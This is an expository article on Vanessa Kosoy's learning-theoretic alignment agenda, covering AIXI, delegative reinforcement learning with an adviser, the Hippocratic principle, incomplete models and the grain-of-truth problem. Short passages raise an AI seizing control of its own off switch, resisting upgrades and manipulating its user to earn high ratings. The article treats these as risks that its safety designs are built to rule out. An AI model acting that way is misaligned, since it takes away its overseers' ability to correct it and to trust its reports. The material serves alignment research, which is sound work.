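# Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic approach to AI alignment

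## What the learning-theoretic agenda is and the ideas it starts from

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research program in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Vanessa Kosoy first described the program in 2018. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents, precise enough to let a researcher specify an AI design and prove, under stated assumptions, that it is safe. Few people work on the program full time. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a request for funding to hire a third researcher, lists Kosoy and Alexander Appel as the whole team of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which carries on the program.

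The agenda's best-known product is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Appel. An ordinary Bayesian agent describes each way the world might be with one probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions and judges each choice by the distribution under which it does worst. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy introduced the framework as a way to handle "non-realizability", where all of an agent's candidate descriptions of the world are wrong. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy 2023) describes infra-Bayesianism as a notable part of the program, though many readers take it for the whole. Other parts include work on agents that reason about their own computations, compact languages for describing complicated worlds, and a proposal for an aligned AI.

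In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* (Petillo, 2023), Kosoy describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns a sophisticated model of the world and uses that model to make long-term plans. This description covers humans and hypothetical aliens as well as machines. Other researchers have also looked for a mathematics of agents, under the name "agent foundations", often with tools from logic. Kosoy's program starts instead from statistical and computational learning theory, which gives the program its name and studies what an algorithm can learn from data and how much data it needs.

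### The case for proof

Kosoy's main argument for a mathematical theory is a comparison with cryptography. A cryptographer proves that nobody can break a protocol unless they can also solve some problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. The protocol may still be unsafe in practice, for example if a user chooses a birthday as a password, but the proof narrows the question of its security to a short list of assumptions that people can examine. A model in which an AI design is provably aligned would, in Kosoy's words, "reduce the problem to becoming confident in the assumptions of the model". She prefers this to a chain of plausible steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an unstated assumption. Where a proof is out of reach, she would accept a rigorous conjecture with strong support, which is what much of cryptography rests on.

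How well the comparison holds depends on the assumptions. The hardness of factoring large numbers is one exact statement, and capable people have tried to disprove it for decades. An assumption about how people's values show in their behavior is harder to state and much harder to test, and Kosoy grants that checking such assumptions may take physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. So the argument supports looking for a model of this kind, but it gives little reason to expect that the assumptions will be easy to believe once they are written down.

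Her second argument is that measurements on today's systems may reveal a trend, but without a theory nobody knows whether it will continue in larger systems or different algorithms. The trend may change suddenly just past the last data point. She told Petillo that climate science is different because physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so forecasters don't have to rely on a correlation. She wants theory and experiment to work together and thinks theory has fallen behind.

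Kosoy acknowledges that theorems about idealized agents don't directly apply to trained systems, because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of why deep learning, the method behind current AI, works as well as it does. She sees several ways to address this. A future theory of deep learning might be combined with the theory of agents, or the theory of agents might lead to new algorithms that people understand from the start. If neither happens, engineers could design practical systems by analogy with simple ones that have proofs, as they have done before in reinforcement learning.

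### Reinforcement learning, with a bird and two levers

The program takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) explains it with the example of a bird that steps on levers to get seeds.

At each time step the bird takes an action (it steps on a lever) and makes an observation (seeds or nothing). The actions and observations so far make up the history. The environment responds to the bird. Formally, it is a function that takes a history and a new action and returns a probability for each possible observation. The bird's rule for acting is its policy, a function that takes any history and returns an action, or a probability for each action. "Always lever 1" is a policy, and so is "stay after seeds, switch after nothing". Each observation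 brings a reward, say 1 for seeds and 0 for nothing. Rewards over an endless life can add up to infinity, so theorists discount them. They multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the sum by 1 − γ, which keeps the total between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more the bird cares about the distant future.

The bird does not know how the levers work. It has two hypotheses, or candidate descriptions of the environment. Under hypothesis A, lever 1 gives seeds with probability 0.8 and lever 2 with probability 0.4. Under hypothesis B, these probabilities are swapped. The bird's prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before observing anything, here one half each. Now the bird steps on lever 1 and gets nothing, which had probability 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B. Bayesian updating multiplies each prior probability by the probability of what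 happened and rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The bird now expects 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 seeds per step from lever 1 and 0.7 from lever 2, so it has reason to switch. In general, an agent must also weigh the immediate reward from a step against the value of what it would learn. A policy that balances the two to earn the highest expected total reward, averaged over the prior, is Bayes-optimal.

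Regret is the reward an agent loses, over a stated period, compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. If A is true, a bird that knew it would stay on lever 1 and collect 80 seeds in 100 steps on average. A bird that tossed a coin at every step would collect 60 on average, so its regret would be 20, and it would keep losing 0.2 seeds per step. A better bird samples both levers for a while and then stays on the one that gives more seeds. Over a long enough life, the seeds lost to sampling become a negligible share of the total. Theorists call a set of hypotheses a learnable class if there are policies, one for each value of γ, whose discounted regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, whichever hypothesis in the set is true. The set containing A and B is learnable, but a set in which one early mistake can ruin all later rewards may not be. Gelb also proves that if a countable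 class is learnable, then Bayes-optimal policies learn it, for any prior that gives each member positive probability.

A lever's chance of giving seeds can depend on what the bird did before. Gelb mentions a lever that always gives seeds if the bird last visited a different lever, and gives them with probability one half otherwise. To predict it, the bird needs to know which lever it used last. Such a fact is called a state, and an environment is a Markov decision process if the present state and the action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Every environment becomes one if the entire history counts as the state, but this is of little practical help because there are then infinitely many states, and the standard efficient learning algorithms need there to be few.

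Suppose, finally, that both levers have this kind of memory while the bird still considers only A and B. Its situation is nonrealizable, meaning that the true environment is not among its hypotheses. (In the realizable case, the true environment is among them and the prior gives it a positive probability, however small.) The best policy is to alternate, which brings seeds at every step. A bird that always steps on the lever its beliefs favor never learns to do this. Whenever it changes levers it gets seeds, which strengthen its belief in the new lever, so it steps there again, this time with only an even chance of seeds. At least half its steps are repeats, so it averages at most 0.75 seeds per step, and its regret grows by at least a quarter of a seed per step. More data cannot help, because updating only moves probability between A and B.

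### AIXI

Kosoy begins from AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI does what the Bayesian bird does, but its hypotheses are all computable environments, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate. Its prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff, formalizes Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI updates this prior on its history and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent can earn a higher expected reward under this prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm.

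Kosoy's overview organizes the foundational part of the program around five problems with this model.

1. No computer can run AIXI, because its hypotheses include programs of unlimited cost, some of which never halt, and no general method can pick those out. Limits on the programs' running time usually give an agent that is computable and still hopelessly slow, while the priors that do allow fast learning are too poor to describe the real world.

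2. AIXI is optimal on average over its prior, and this guarantees nothing about the one environment it actually faces. Kosoy wants regret bounds, proven ceilings on an agent's regret that hold in each environment separately, and AIXI satisfies none over the class of all computable environments.

3. AIXI's rewards depend on what it observes, whereas a person can care how many people suffer from malaria without ever seeing one of them. One can convert such a value into a value about observations by averaging over everything unobserved, but the average mixes different possible universes, and two agents with different senses are left with no common terms in which their values could agree.

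4. AIXI judges how simple a hypothesis is by the length of a program that predicts the agent's own observations from its own actions, as if the agent held a special place in the universe. Physicists look for simplicity in the equations for particles and fields, and those same laws would be monstrously complicated as rules for the colors that fall on somebody's retina.

5. AIXI tells a designer what an ideal agent would do once the designer has chosen a goal, and gives no method for examining an animal or a trained network to determine whether it is an agent and what it is after. A naive method fails at once, because any behavior whatever is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way.

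The second problem matters partly because people live in one universe, so they need more than good performance on average across many. An agent can also do best on average and still behave absurdly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts an example by Jan Leike and Hutter, in which the prior gives great weight to environments that give no further reward once the agent departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI with that prior is Bayes-optimal, but it follows the policy forever and never learns whether departing from it would really end its rewards. Kosoy adds a practical reason for wanting stronger guarantees. An AI that is to learn human values must be able to learn them in a reasonable time from the data it will have, and a regret bound is the kind of theorem that would settle whether it can. She also points to evolution, which selected people for gathering berries and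 running away from lions and produced a species that designs rockets. Some guarantee seems to hold beyond the training environment in that case, though the example does not reveal its form.

Even the form of a reasonable bound is hard to guess, because an environment with a short description can still take a long time to learn. Kosoy gives the example of a terminal that gives a reward only when the agent enters the right password, and sends the agent back to the beginning after a wrong one. If the password has twenty binary digits, there are about a million possibilities, and an agent that tries them one by one will on average go through half of them. Yet the password adds only twenty bits to the description of the environment, and an agent that knew it would need only about twenty keystrokes. So no bound that grows moderately with the length of the description and the number of steps between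 states can hold for this environment.

Of the cases that follow, irreversible mistakes, the incomplete prior, Ellsberg's urn, Newcomb's problem, the adversarial slot machine and the repeated game bear on the second problem. The search for faster learners bears on the first. The agent that must find itself in the universe bears on the fourth, and the question of whether such an agent can count a computation as bad bears on the third. The measures of agency and the alignment proposal that uses them bear on the fifth.

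People often ask Kosoy how a particular one of these problems relates to AI safety. She can sometimes point to a specific link, but her main answer is the same for all of them. She argues that if an AI lacks some aspect of agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AIs. If it has that aspect, its designers don't know why or how, and it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large effect that they didn't account for will tend to make them miss.

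The first half of this dilemma depends on the job Kosoy has in mind, which is an AI capable enough to defend against other AIs. A reader who expects protection to come from regulation or narrower tools need not accept it. One objection to the second half is that engineers constantly use things they only partly understand and make them safe by testing. Kosoy replies, in the conversation with Petillo, that trial and error no longer works once a single error can kill everyone. The strength of the dilemma depends a good deal on whether AI will give smaller warnings first, a question she found difficult.

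## An agent that can make irreversible mistakes: learning with an adviser

The bird in the last section could step on the wrong lever a hundred times and still have both levers to choose from. Suppose instead that an agent chooses once between actions A and B and then stays forever in the state its choice leads to. In environment 1, A leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and B leads to a state that gives 0. In environment 2, it is the other way around. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses such a pair of environments to show why AIXI does not satisfy any regret bound over all computable environments. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory* gives a version in which the two states are Heaven and Hell.

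Total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that knew its environment would earn 1 in either case. A learner that chooses A with probability p earns p on average in environment 1 and 1 − p in environment 2. Its regret is therefore 1 − p in the first and p in the second, which add up to 1. With p = 0.9, for example, its regret is 0.1 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives a regret of 0.5 in both, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret. None of these figures depends on γ, so a longer time horizon does not reduce the regret, and no learnable class can contain both environments.

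The state that has reward 0 is a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow at least linearly with the number of steps. Learning algorithms with good guarantees tend to enter every trap they encounter, because they explore by trying everything. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes. Some return the agent to its starting state after each episode. Others compare the agent in each episode only with the best possible performance from the state its earlier mistakes left it in. Under this second approach, an agent that wrecks a spaceship in its first episode has no regret in later episodes, because no other agent could do better with the wrecked ship. Kosoy considers such assumptions unacceptable for spaceships, surgery and rescue work, at least where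 no simulation is faithful enough to train in.

A Bayesian agent can still choose an action in these cases. If it gives environment 1 a probability of 0.9, it takes A and accepts a one-in-ten risk of disaster. But the best choice is hard to compute once the agent must plan many steps ahead. Finding a Bayes-optimal policy in the presence of traps is NP-hard, even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. A fast general method for it would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. According to *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, even approximate answers are hard to compute once the permitted error is on the order of one divided by the number of hypotheses.

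Without traps, an agent can get close to Bayes-optimal performance by posterior sampling. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates its beliefs, and draws again. With traps, this method is almost certain to fail given enough time, because any draw may produce a false hypothesis under which entering a trap looks like a good choice. Kosoy leaves open whether some fast algorithm could guarantee a useful fraction of the Bayes-optimal reward. She also hopes that metacognitive agents, which learn about computations by running programs, will help. A later section describes these agents.

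### Asking for help

Since 2018, Kosoy's approach has been to state a guarantee that would make an AI safe and then look for an algorithm that provably satisfies it. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, the researcher Steven Byrnes calls this "desiderata-first" and contrasts it with the more common practice of taking an algorithm that might lead to powerful AI and asking how to make it safe. Delegative reinforcement learning is an early example of the desiderata-first approach. Kosoy wanted a regret bound that holds despite traps. The two-state example shows that an agent with no outside knowledge cannot have such a bound, so she added an adviser who has some of that knowledge.

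At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the adviser, who chooses an action from the same list. After delegating, the agent observes the adviser's action and the new state. Byrnes suggests picturing a person at a keyboard and an AI that can press the same keys through software. A person and a robot cooking together would not fit this setup, because they have different bodies and act at the same time.

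Kosoy calls an adviser ε-sane if, in every state, it avoids all actions that lower the best reward attainable in the long run and has a probability above ε of taking some particular action that is optimal for the long run. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both an environment and an adviser, and the adviser must be ε-sane for that environment.

In the two-state example, the agent learns which environment it is in by delegating once, with zero regret. A sane adviser never takes B in environment 1 or A in environment 2, so when the agent sees the adviser take A, it concludes that it is in environment 1.

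The adviser need not be good at the task. Neither of the bird's levers is a trap, so an adviser who picks levers by tossing a coin is sane for any ε below one half. A bird that always delegated to this adviser would do no better than chance, and its regret would keep growing. A useful algorithm must therefore learn from the adviser which actions are safe and work out for itself which of them are best. Kosoy's algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling.

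1. The agent starts with equal belief in each of N hypotheses and divides time into episodes of T steps.
2. At the start of an episode it draws a hypothesis according to its beliefs and adopts an optimal policy for it, choosing one whose actions the adviser in that hypothesis would take with probability above ε.
3. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still holds. If under any of them the adviser would never take this action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
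4. It updates its beliefs on the new state and on anything the adviser did, and permanently discards each hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
5. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the episode ends, and delegates when there is none.

As long as the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis, every action it takes by itself is one the real adviser might have taken, so none of these actions can lead into a trap. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1). The threshold also lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a single far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent delegating for a very long time.

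The agent does not delegate often, because it learns from each delegation. When it delegates under step 3, it assigns probability at least η to a hypothesis under which the adviser takes the action in question with probability above ε, and at least η to one under which the adviser never takes it. Watching the adviser therefore gives the agent, on average, information of at least order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

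### The theorem

Let m be the number of actions and let t be a measure, averaged over the hypotheses, of how much a nonfatal error can cost. Kosoy proves that there is a constant C such that, if the adviser is ε-sane under every hypothesis and γ is close enough to 1, the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C × [ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)·T·ln N/η) + (1 − γ)·T·ln N·(1/ε + m)/η²].

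The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and the second the loss from ending an episode in a state that is worse than necessary but not ruinous. The third covers the reward lost while the agent follows wrong hypotheses, and the fourth the loss from delegating to an adviser who may do poorly.

The designer is free to choose η and T. If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), then for γ above a certain threshold the regret under each single hypothesis is less than

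C × [N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + m)·(t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4).

The bound on regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the agent learns the class despite the traps. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter to the agent. If that number grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on regret falls to a tenth of its previous value. The bound on delegations rises tenfold, but as a share of those steps it falls by a factor of 1,000.

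The bound is nevertheless very weak in absolute terms. Regret can never exceed 1. With 100 hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, and generously assuming that C is 1 and t is 0, the bound falls below 1 only when the agent looks ahead more than about 55 trillion steps. The main reason is the sixth power of N. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but this theorem doesn't prove that it does. *Entropic Regret I* is the first part of a series that seeks a finer bound, based on the entropy of the prior (how much uncertainty it contains) and a measure of the dimension of the set of hypotheses. It proves a result only for deterministic environments without traps.

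The theorem also requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. The agent must see the full state at every step and know the reward of each state in advance. The designer must fix γ before the agent starts, because η and T depend on it. The agent's list of hypotheses must include the true environment with a correct description of the adviser, so the theorem covers only the realizable case.

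### How much the adviser has to know

Kosoy calls her assumptions about the adviser relatively mild. This is true of the second condition, which is satisfied by an adviser who does the right thing one time in a hundred. But the agent's safety depends on the first condition, which is very strict. The adviser must have zero probability of taking a harmful irreversible action in any state, including states that no human has ever faced. Even an action that permanently gives up one percent of the attainable reward violates this condition.

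People can avoid the traps that they or their teachers know about. For decades engineers filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, and a sensible adviser would have approved, because nobody yet knew that these gases damage the ozone layer. An agent with such an adviser would have concluded that using them was safe.

Small errors by the adviser can also have large effects on this algorithm. Suppose that in the two-state example the adviser picks the wrong action one time in a hundred, and the agent's hypotheses correctly include this. The adviser might then take either action, so both A and B pass the check in step 3 and the agent does not delegate at all. It draws one of its two hypotheses at random and acts on it, and half the time it ends up in the trap. The adviser alone would end up there one time in a hundred. A designer could replace "never" in step 3 with "very rarely", but Kosoy's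 theorem does not cover that version.

If the hypotheses leave out the possibility of error, a mistaken action may fit a false hypothesis and contradict the true one, whose probability then drops to zero and stays there. The action may also contradict every hypothesis the agent still holds, in which case the update divides by zero and Kosoy lets the algorithm do anything. The theorem also doesn't cover manipulation of the adviser. It assumes that the adviser's behavior depends only on the current state and is sane in every state, which excludes states in which somebody has deceived or drugged the adviser.

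Kosoy responds to worries of this kind in a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. She says she starts with as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, provided that some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution. An earlier design required the user's most likely action to be the best one. Delegative reinforcement learning requires only that the adviser sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap, and a later proposal assumes even less. This is a fair defense of the paper as a first step, but a designer whose adviser is an ordinary person still can't rely on the paper's guarantee.

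Byrnes more generally questions deriving safety from regret bounds. The argument he doubts is that an AI that seized control of its own off switch would score badly on a well-chosen objective, so a proof that the AI scores well would also prove that it leaves the switch alone. Byrnes expects powerful AIs to improve their models of the world by planning and reflecting, much as they pursue any other goal. He thinks researchers would have to rule out the dangerous behavior in such a system before they could prove any regret bound for it. Kosoy answers that she makes no strong claim about how future algorithms will work inside, and that a regret bound is a useful standard for them regardless. Her answer leaves open whether safety has to be proved before the regret bound.

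### Starting from what is already safe

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes another approach to traps, the expanding safety envelope. The agent needs no adviser during learning, but it starts with a policy that it knows to be safe, or with at least one action known to be safe in every state that such actions can reach. Exploring these may reveal further safe actions, which it can explore in turn. Similarly, someone crossing a frozen lake can drill a test hole one step ahead before moving. The guarantee would compare the agent, in the long run, with the best policy that uses only safe actions it could have discovered this way.

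This is a lower standard than the best policy overall. If the only way to a great reward involves a risk that cannot be tested safely, an agent that never takes it has no regret under this standard. The approach does not help with the original two-state example, which offers no safe action to start from. Kosoy also notes that an agent with a rich prior can at best establish approximately that an action is safe, because the action will always be dangerous under some hypothesis. She thinks optimality guarantees are probably intractable for an agent that sometimes takes such risks. A conditional guarantee may be feasible, which would begin to apply once the agent's beliefs come close to a prior under which it can discover safe actions step by step.

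Kosoy's Hippocratic principle changes the standard of comparison again, requiring that an AI not make things worse than they would have been if the user had carried on alone. In each universe the AI considers possible, the loss is the value the user would have reached alone minus the value reached with the AI, both judged by the user's own values, or zero if that difference is negative. The principle requires the average loss over the AI's prior to stay below some small number, at whatever time it is measured. Because the loss is never negative, gains in one universe cannot offset losses in another. If an AI assigns probability 1/2 to each of two universes, and would improve matters by 0.5 in one and worsen them by 0.1 in the other, its expected gain is 0.2, but its Hippocratic loss is 0.05.

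An AI that always delegates satisfies the principle trivially. To show that a useful AI could satisfy it too, Kosoy sketched a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user works on a long task and keeps reporting how likely success and failure are at each future time if the work continues without help. The AI learns to predict what the user might do over the next short period and how the user would then rate the prospects. It picks at random from the fraction of these courses of action that would lead to the best ratings, then repeats the process for the next period.

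The random choice protects against manipulation. A user might give a high rating because someone hacked the channel or because the AI's actions clouded the user's judgment, and an AI that maximized the rating would seek out such cases. Suppose the user, working alone, has a 0.1 percent chance of being corrupted in this way during the period. If the AI picks at random from the best tenth of the user's possible courses of action, that chance can grow at most tenfold, to 1 percent. Kosoy counts this kind of corruption as failure, so when a user reports a low risk of failing soon, that figure is also an upper bound on the risk of corruption. Unlike the sane adviser, this user may occasionally go wrong. But the protection depends on an accurate estimate of the short-term risk, which is hard to give for a kind of manipulation the user has never heard of.

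Kosoy regards the Hippocratic principle as a weak form of corrigibility, the property of an AI that does not resist changes by its designers. She finds corrigibility in general hard to define, because a flaw that ruins an AI's goals could just as easily ruin its willingness to accept correction. The Hippocratic principle specifies the part that must not be flawed, which is the AI's information about the user's behavior and preferences. To resist an upgrade, an AI would need a plan that the user might plausibly have followed and that ends with the user reporting satisfaction. Kosoy thinks such a plan is unlikely to exist.

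One objection to the protocol is that an AI that only takes steps its user would rate highly can't play moves that people consider bad, and chess programs beat people partly by playing such moves. Kosoy replies that the AI could string together many short sequences, each of which the user would have found only with luck, and so play much better than the user. She concedes that it would still be weaker than a program that simply tries to win, and might not be able to compete with an unaligned AI without this limit, but she thinks it might be good enough.

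## A predictor whose hypotheses leave out the truth

Kosoy's theorem about advisers holds only if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb (2025) shows what can go wrong when it isn't, using an agent that only predicts coin flips.

The predictor assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. Bayesian updating then gives Laplace's rule of succession. After h heads in N flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(N + 2). If the flips are independent with a fixed bias, the forecast converges to that bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the truth is not among the hypotheses, but the forecast still converges to 1/2, the bias that predicts the sequence best.

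Now suppose the sequence consists of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The table gives the forecast at the end of each block.

| Block just ended | Heads so far | Tails so far | Probability that the next flip is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| 2 tails | 1 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.600 |
| 4 heads | 5 | 2 | 6/9 ≈ 0.667 |
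| 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 11/17 ≈ 0.647 |
| 16 heads | 21 | 10 | 22/33 ≈ 0.667 |
| 32 tails | 21 | 42 | 43/65 ≈ 0.662 |

Each block is one flip longer than all earlier blocks together, so when it ends it makes up about half of all flips. Earlier blocks with the same outcome add an eighth, a thirty-second and so on, and the total approaches 2/3. The predictor therefore ends each block giving a probability of about 2/3 to an outcome that never occurs in the next one. It favors the wrong outcome for about the first third of every block, or 11 flips in the block of 32 tails and about 350,000 in a block of about a million. More data does not help, because the blocks grow as fast as the data. Someone who expected each flip to match the last would be wrong only once per block.

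### Why the truth is bound to be missing

A designer could add this sequence to the predictor's hypotheses, but adding hypotheses can't make them cover the real world. As Kosoy explains on AXRP, an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent does. The world contains the agent, as well as many processes that take more computation than it does. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity. Kosoy says that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They give this belief probability one, so no observation can change it.

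Prediction also leads to a paradox when the agent can learn what somebody has predicted about it, because it may then do the opposite. Two agents that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, since each simulation contains another. If one agent has a perfect model of a second, the second cannot have a perfect model of the first, because that model would include a perfect model of the second agent itself.

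In a comment on Gelb's post, Vinayak Pathak asked when learning requires an exact simulation. Pathak's example is a learner that must find out which of two functions produced the labels on networks of points and lines. One function gives the size of the largest group of points in which every two share a line, and the other gives the size of the largest group in which no two do. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either for large networks, but a learner that can choose the network needs only one label to tell them apart. If it joins every pair of n points, the first function gives n and the second gives 1.

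A commenter replied that this is true but "mostly immaterial", because outside contrived examples, classes that are feasible to learn rarely contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. A learner can also identify the right hypothesis without being able to use it. Pathak's learner knows the right function after one label but still cannot predict the label of a large new network, and an agent that plans ahead needs such predictions.

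### Agents that are in each other's hypotheses

Game theorists met the same difficulty in the 1990s. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and plays the best response to its beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, provided that each player's prior gives the others' actual strategies positive probability. This condition is called a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using.

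In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the best response to uncertainty over which of them the opponent is playing. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed time, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, puts the best response outside the class.

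Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can query the oracle about whether another program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that other program also queries the oracle. A program could even query whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random. If both answers are equally likely, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong.

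The class of strategies that programs can compute with one such oracle contains every computable strategy and the best responses for a wide range of priors over the class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and they supplied a proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce answers that converge to the oracle's, but without any sign of how close they are.

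A more serious objection is that all the agents must share the same oracle. Suppose two programs each query an oracle for the other's more likely output and then return that output. One reflective oracle answers 1 to both, while another answers 0 to both, and each is consistent with what the programs then do. If the first program uses one oracle and the second uses the other, both predictions are wrong. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs. Agents built separately by different people have no obvious way to agree on one.

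### Hypotheses about part of the world

Kosoy instead allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Her example on AXRP is an infinite sequence of bits. One could suspect that every even-numbered bit is 0 and have no opinion on the odd-numbered ones, which may even follow a pattern that no program can compute.

A single probability distribution cannot leave the probabilities of the odd bits unspecified, and neither can a mixture of distributions, which is itself a distribution. This can lead to bad predictions. Suppose a Bayesian gives two hypotheses equal weight. Under the first, every even bit is 0 and each odd bit is 0 with probability 0.9. Under the second, all bits are fair coin tosses. In fact the even bits are all 0 and the odd bits are all 1. Each pair of bits then has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.25 under the second. After ten pairs the first has about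 one ten-thousandth of the weight of the second, so the Bayesian treats the even bits as coin tosses, although the first hypothesis was right about every one of them.

Adding a third hypothesis, in which the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin flips, would fix this case. But the same problem can occur in a larger mixture whenever a hypothesis that is wrong about the even bits predicts the odd bits well enough to make up for it.

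*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) made partial hypotheses precise. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences that is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The model for the even bits contains all distributions under which every even bit is certain to be 0. Other models only limit probabilities. For example, if observations can be 0, 1 or 2, a model might contain all distributions that give each a probability of at least 0.1. This model covers any process seen through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random symbol 30 percent of the time.

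Her main theorem applies to any countable list of incomplete models that satisfy a mild condition on how they are updated. For any such list, there is a single forecaster whose distance from each model that contains the true distribution goes to zero with probability 1. This holds even if an adversary chooses the odd bits after seeing the forecasts.

The distance between two distributions depends on how much their expected values differ for quantities that change smoothly with the sequence. Kosoy rescales the distance at each step so that agreement about the known past does not hide disagreement about the future. The scale determines how far ahead the forecast must be reliable.

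The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a prediction market. Each model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecast differs from it. Suppose a ticket costs 0.8 and pays 1 if the next even bit is 0. A gambler who trusts the even-bit model buys it and gains 0.2. If the price stayed that low at infinitely many even positions, the gambler's profit would grow without limit. Kosoy shows that prices exist at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, and that this limits what each of them can earn. The ticket's price must therefore approach 1.

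This result lies between two standard kinds of guarantee. In the realizable case, the truth must be one of the hypotheses. In agnostic learning, the truth can be anything and the forecaster only has to do about as well as its best hypothesis, but such guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts. Kosoy's forecaster needs just one of its hypotheses to be a true partial description. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and she does not analyze how much computation the forecast takes.

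### What simplicity priors learn anyway

A Bayesian with a rich enough prior may not need partial hypotheses to learn the even bits. Solomonoff's simplicity prior, which AIXI uses, covers only computable hypotheses. If the odd bits are uncomputable, the true hypothesis is not among them, so the usual convergence theorem does not apply. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) argues that the predictor still learns every computable pattern that covers only some of the bits. Such a pattern is a computable rule that takes the bits so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule's predictions are never wrong, the probability that the predictor gives to the correct bit approaches 1 wherever the rule makes a prediction, however the other bits arise.

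The theorem holds if one rescales the predictor's probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to 1. The raw probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop or run forever without output. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, but a predictor that uses the raw probabilities never becomes confident of this.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, point out that the 2011 proof relies on an unpublished result for which they could find no public source. Their separate proof also bounds the errors, where an error is the probability assigned to the wrong bit. For a pattern whose program is k bits long, the sum of the squared errors is at most of order k⁴ × 4^k. The sum is finite, so the errors go to zero, but each extra bit in the program roughly quadruples the bound. For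 some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, but at most slightly faster than the square of the logarithm of the sequence's length. If a k-bit program instead generates the entire sequence, the unsquared errors add up to at most about 0.7k plus a constant.

The prospects are better for classification. One of their examples is a program that tells black-and-white films from color ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over films is very complicated. If the classifier runs within a fixed time limit, their bound on the squared errors grows only slightly faster than k³, no matter how the films are chosen.

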